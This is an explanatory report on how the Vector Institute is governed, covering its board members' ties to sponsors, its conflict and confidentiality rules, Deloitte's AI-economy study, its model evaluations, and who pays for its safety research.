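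Anthropic also promised hundreds of startups affiliated with the three institutes at least US$5,000 each in credits. If all of the roughly 294 companies in FastLane accepted, they would receive about US$1.5 million in credits, probably more than Vector itself would receive.

Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, questioned in BetaKit's *Which LLMs are secretly Canadian* whether credits count as investment. The article added that Anthropic was probably betting that the institutions would get locked into its product. Lock-in seems a greater risk for startups than for researchers, who can often repeat an experiment on another company's model. A startup that has built its product around Claude may find it expensive to switch when the free credits run out.

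## Who governs Vector, and how to judge whether sponsors shape its research

### What the board and the chief executive decide

Vector's board of directors chooses the chief executive and approves the institute's plans and any unusual or costly commitments. When Garth Gibson decided not to seek a second term in 2022, the board began an outside search for his successor, according to the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2022).

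The Vector Institute's *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2026) lists the decisions that need a board resolution. They include any purchase or sale of real estate, any consulting contract over $100,000, and any commitment outside the approved plan that could cost Vector more than $100,000.

The chief executive can sign most contracts worth less than $2.5 million, while the board chair or treasurer usually has to sign those worth $2.5 million or more. However, the chief executive can sign sponsorship agreements of any value. Without this exception, a five-year Platinum sponsorship at the 2017 rate, which totals exactly $2.5 million, would need the chair's or treasurer's signature. The exception keeps directors out of routine deals with companies they may know, but it gives the chief executive, who also approves sponsored research, a lot of discretion.

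The research director is a working professor. An engineering professor held the post earlier, according to the University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Institute Names U of G Engineering Prof Research Director*. Daniel Roy followed, and Pascal Poupart became interim director in January 2026. The delegation policy does not list the post among those that can approve small purchases, which suggests that the role is scientific rather than financial.

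It is less clear how directors get their seats. Under the federal law that governs Vector, a corporation's members elect its directors, but Vector's annual report does not identify those members. The delegation policy quotes only the bylaw clause on who can sign documents. Neither document shows whether a government or a sponsor has a right to a seat.

The University of Toronto and the University of Waterloo may each have a seat on the Vector Institute's board by custom. Former directors include Vivek Goel and Melanie Woodin of Toronto and Pearl Sullivan of Waterloo, and the current board includes a research leader from each university.

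### The eleven directors

The Vector Institute named these directors in its 2025-26 report. (A dash marks a director with no known post of that kind.)

| Director | Posts at sponsors | Posts in universities, CIFAR or government |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Clark (chair) | Former: TD, Thomson Reuters | Former adviser to an Ontario premier |
| Shauneen Bruder | Current: CN. Former: RBC | Former chair of the University of Guelph's board |
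| Ashley Casovan | – | Former federal official |
| Melissa M. Chee | – | Has led ventureLAB, a publicly supported technology hub |
| Leah Cowen | – | Has led research at the University of Toronto |
| Charmaine Dean | – | Has led research at the University of Waterloo |
| Janet L. Ecker | – | Former Ontario finance minister |
| Chaviva Hosek | – | Former president of CIFAR and former Ontario minister |
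| Michael Serbinis | Founder of League | – |
| Jamie Wallace | – | Current: Supply Ontario. Former: Ontario premier's office |
| Miyo Yamashita | Former: Deloitte, TD, MindBridge | Former: University of Toronto |

Bruder has the clearest current tie to a sponsor. She chairs the board of CN, a Gold sponsor that re-elected her in May 2026, according to Progressive Railroading's *CN reinstalls Bruder as chair, seats 11 management selections on board* (2026). CN's *Board Mandate* mentions her seat at Vector, so neither organization hides the link. Her tie to RBC is older, since she retired from the bank in October 2019.

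Serbinis founded League, a health technology company and Bronze sponsor. If he still runs or owns part of League, he has a financial interest in a company that buys Vector's services. The Bronze fee was only $20,000 a year in 2017, however.

Clark ran TD from 2002 to 2014, so he had left the bank before Vector existed. The Vector Institute's *Ed Clark* still lists him as a director of Thomson Reuters, a Platinum sponsor, but he no longer holds that seat. Shareholders re-elected him in June 2024 (Thomson Reuters, 2024), but he was not among the directors elected a year later (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and does not appear in Thomson Reuters (2026).

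His investment work may matter more. Radical Ventures' *Ed Clark* lists him as a partner in the firm, which invests in AI companies and could profit from startups that Vector helps. The page still lists him on the Thomson Reuters board, so it may be out of date. Jordan Jacobs, who co-founded Radical, is a former Vector director.

Yamashita was formerly TD's global chief privacy officer, a senior partner at Deloitte and chief strategy officer at MindBridge, a Bronze sponsor. Since July 2021 she has led the charity that raises money for Toronto's Princess Margaret Cancer Centre, according to the Vector Institute.

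Ontario's government also has close links to the board. The Vector Institute describes Wallace as chief executive of Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, and a former chief of staff to the premier. He served the Progressive Conservative government, while Clark had advised Kathleen Wynne, the previous premier and a Liberal. Alan Veerman, who runs Vector's operations and finances and supports the board, spent more than 14 years in Ontario's government, according to the Vector Institute's *Alan Veerman*.

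Directors with a current link to a sponsor are a small minority, so sponsors could not outvote the rest of the board. Proving that a sponsor had used its link would require minutes or testimony showing that a director helped decide a matter affecting their own company, and Vector's annual reports include no minutes. A shared outlook seems a more realistic concern than sponsors controlling the board. A board led by a former bank chief executive may readily see business adoption as the best measure of success, even if no sponsor asks it to.

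### Rules on conflicts and confidentiality

The Vector Institute (2024) gives everyone who joins its community a code of conduct, which covers employees, faculty members and contractors. They must avoid actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest, and must not help an outside organization get preferential treatment from Vector. The code refers them to a separate board policy on conflicts of interest for details.

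The code does not include that policy, so it doesn't specify when a director must leave a discussion, or whether a professor must report a second job or shares in a company. These details matter more than the general promise, because almost any institute would promise to avoid conflicts of interest.

Vector's confidentiality rules make improper influence harder to detect. The Vector Institute (2025) commits to academic freedom and does not censor information on its networks, but anyone who uses its systems must never disclose "any confidential information about Vector, its partners, or its industry sponsors". Under another clause, on email and social media, users may not share any information about sponsors, though Vector allows some exceptions for joint projects.

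A researcher who saw a sponsor press for a change might therefore hesitate to speak publicly, so a lack of public complaints is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The code does protect people who report violations to Vector's management in good faith.

The same documents give governments more explicit powers. Vector must follow a communications protocol in its funding agreement with Ontario, and it follows the province's purchasing rules. It can also inspect files on its systems to enforce its accountability agreements with governments. Neither document gives sponsors comparable powers, although their private agreements with Vector might.

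### Money and the choice of programs

The Vector Institute could survive losing any single sponsor, but sponsors matter more as a group. Their fees fund its industry innovation program and related work. In 2024-25 they paid $3.77 million more than the program itself cost. Vector could use the difference for related programs, administration or savings, so it has a reason to keep sponsors satisfied beyond covering the cost of the program they use.

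To show that this dependence affects research, someone would need a case in which Vector dropped or softened a project after a sponsor objected or threatened to leave, and no such case is on record.

Sponsors influence the industry program because Vector designed it to serve them. The 14 new collaborations in 2024-25 included work on managing organizational change and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Both are useful to banks and consulting firms.

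Faculty research looks quite different. Freda Shi and her co-authors tested whether language models could analyze a new language as a field linguist would, and found that the models fell short. A team co-led by Parvin Mousavi designed a cheap 3D-printed guide for kidney procedures in hospitals that can't afford navigation equipment. Jeff Clune's team built an AI system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers by itself.

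Vector chose these examples for its annual report, but its paper counts also suggest that sponsors inspire only a small share of its research. In 2024-25, its engineers produced more than 30 papers, while its whole research community presented more than 369. Even if sponsors had inspired all of the engineers' papers, that would be about one for every twelve the community presented.

Counting papers would not show whether researchers avoid questions that sponsors might dislike. A better test would compare what professors studied before and after they joined Vector, and compare both with the work of similar professors elsewhere. Fourteen professors joined in 2025-26, so this should be possible in a few years.

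### Researchers with ties to companies

Sanja Fidler co-founded Vector and is a professor at the University of Toronto. She holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and is vice-president of AI research at NVIDIA, a Platinum sponsor that makes the chips on which much AI research runs. The annual report discloses these posts, but not how she divides her time or whether she has any part in Vector's dealings with NVIDIA.

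Ownership of Fidler's inventions could also be hard to settle. If another organization helped create an invention, that organization's affiliation agreement with the Vector Institute determines whether Vector's ownership policy applies. But Vector lists no companies among its affiliates, only universities, hospitals and research centres. If Fidler invented something using both Vector's and NVIDIA's computers, her two employers might need a separate contract to decide who owned it.

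Evidence of improper influence would include a paper that NVIDIA blocked or a Vector chip purchase that Fidler helped decide, but neither is on record. There is also a good argument for letting researchers hold second jobs in industry. Geoffrey Hinton was working part-time at Google when Vector opened, and Vector might have lost both him and Fidler if it had banned such jobs. Their students may also learn from research that universities can't afford to do alone.

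Companies also support Vector's professors directly. In 2025 and 2026 Xiaoxiao Li received two research awards from Amazon, one from Google and one from NVIDIA. Hongyang Zhang received one from Google. Universities usually administer awards like these, so the money probably doesn't appear in Vector's accounts. Industry's 25% share of Vector's revenue may therefore understate how much companies support its researchers.

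This kind of support is common. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the public CVs and websites of computer science professors at four universities, including Toronto. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The finding is relevant to Vector because more of its researchers work at the University of Toronto than at any other university. But the study did not test whether the funding changed anyone's results, and it did not examine Vector's sponsorships.

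Some Vector researchers and managers also advise the government that funds them. In 2024-25 Clune, David Duvenaud, David Lie and Deval Pandya, then Vector's head of AI engineering, joined a federal advisory group on AI safety. Vector staff also took part in government consultations on computing infrastructure, for which Vector wanted more public money. Such advice could also benefit companies that need AI talent and computing, even if they didn't ask for it.

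### Deloitte's economic research

Deloitte is a Gold sponsor of Vector and also one of its suppliers. It helps prepare the yearly figures on Ontario's AI economy, and in 2025-26 Vector commissioned it to estimate what AI had added to the Canadian economy. Vector described the work in a GlobeNewswire release as research "by Vector prepared by Deloitte".

Deloitte estimated that AI-related jobs added between $82 billion and $100 billion to the national economy from 2019 to 2024. Vector's president, Glenda Crisp, gave only the top of that range in her annual report message, writing that AI had "already contributed $100 billion". Deloitte projected another $298 billion by 2035.

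The Ontario figures are hard to reconcile. The report credits AI jobs with at least $42 billion over five years, at an average of $199,000 per job per year. That implies an average of about 42,000 jobs, but the report counts only 39,327 at the end of a period of rapid growth. Deloitte may have used a broader definition of AI jobs for the $42 billion estimate.

Deloitte and Vector both benefit if AI looks important to the economy, because Deloitte sells advice on AI and Vector asks governments for funding. None of this shows that Deloitte changed its numbers to please Vector, or that sponsoring Vector won it the contract. Vector also published unwelcome figures, including a 23% fall in AI research spending in Ontario in 2025-26.

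The annual report omits the study's price and how Vector chose Deloitte. If the contract was worth more than $100,000, Vector's policy required the board to approve it. Another part of the policy lets the chief executive approve consulting contracts of up to $1 million after a competition, but the stricter rule appears to take priority. The most useful evidence would be a record of competing bids and a detailed account of Deloitte's method.

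### The evaluation of 11 AI models

Vector's engineers tested 11 leading AI models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure qualities such as accuracy and reliability. Vector researchers had developed several of the benchmarks. Two of Vector's sponsors, Google and Cohere, develop such models, but neither of Vector's last two annual reports names the 11 models or describes how the team handled conflicts of interest.

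A biased evaluator could choose tests that suit a sponsor's model, leave out a strong competitor or play down a poor result. Vector reduced these risks by releasing its code and results, so other researchers can repeat the tests and challenge the scores. This protects against bias better than a promise of impartiality, but it does less against a biased choice of models or benchmarks, because anyone who repeats the same tests will repeat those choices.

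Vector's engineers have published results that AI companies might not welcome. They developed HumaniBench, which tests for qualities such as fairness and empathy, and found biases in nearly all the leading models.

Anthropic's credits came too late to affect the evaluation of 11 models, but they would be relevant to any later study that included Claude. Vector could easily address the problem by stating beside each score whether the model's developer gives Vector money or services.

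### Safety research and who pays for it

Nine people from Vector's community joined the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program in 2025-26. They are three Canada CIFAR AI Chairs (Alán Aspuru-Guzik, Gillian Hadfield and Sheila McIlraith), two Faculty Affiliates and four postdoctoral fellows. CIFAR runs the program for the federal institute, so Vector's sponsors do not control who takes part. Nicolas Papernot, another Vector professor, became co-director of the program the year before.

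| Work | Who pays | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Projects and training for sponsors | Mainly sponsors | $5.32 million in 2024-25 |
| Faculty research | Universities, Ottawa and other funders | Most of the community's 451 papers in 2025-26 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program | Ottawa, through CIFAR | Nine new participants from Vector in 2025-26 |
| Engineers' safety tools and tests | Accounts give no breakdown | Part of a $5.60 million engineering budget in 2024-25 |

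The nine people who joined this one program in one year make up less than 1% of the 1,488 researchers in Vector's community, but others work on safety outside the program. For example, Vector's engineers helped the UK AI Security Institute develop Inspect Evals, a free platform for testing the safety of AI models.

The accounts list the engineers' work under "business acceleration" and do not separate safety from help for startups. Readers therefore cannot tell from the accounts how much Vector spends on safety, or whether sponsors pay for any of it.

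### How well the safeguards work

The usual replies to concerns about sponsors apply best to professors. Universities employ them, so they would keep their jobs even if every sponsor left Vector. CIFAR awards the Chairs, and Vector's policy protects professors' freedom to publish. But a smaller share of professors now hold Chairs, because most of those who joined in 2025-26 have none.

Vector's engineers have less protection than the professors. Vector employs them directly, they work closely with sponsors, and Vector's guarantee of freedom to publish does not mention them. They also test AI models that sponsors may have developed. Anyone looking for sponsor influence should therefore examine the engineers' work first.

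Vector also gets most of its revenue from governments, which limits what sponsors can demand. But public money can serve commercial aims too, a concern Ana Brandusescu raised in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada: Public Investments, Private Interests* (2021). Even if every sponsor left, Vector's government grants would still require it to help companies adopt AI.
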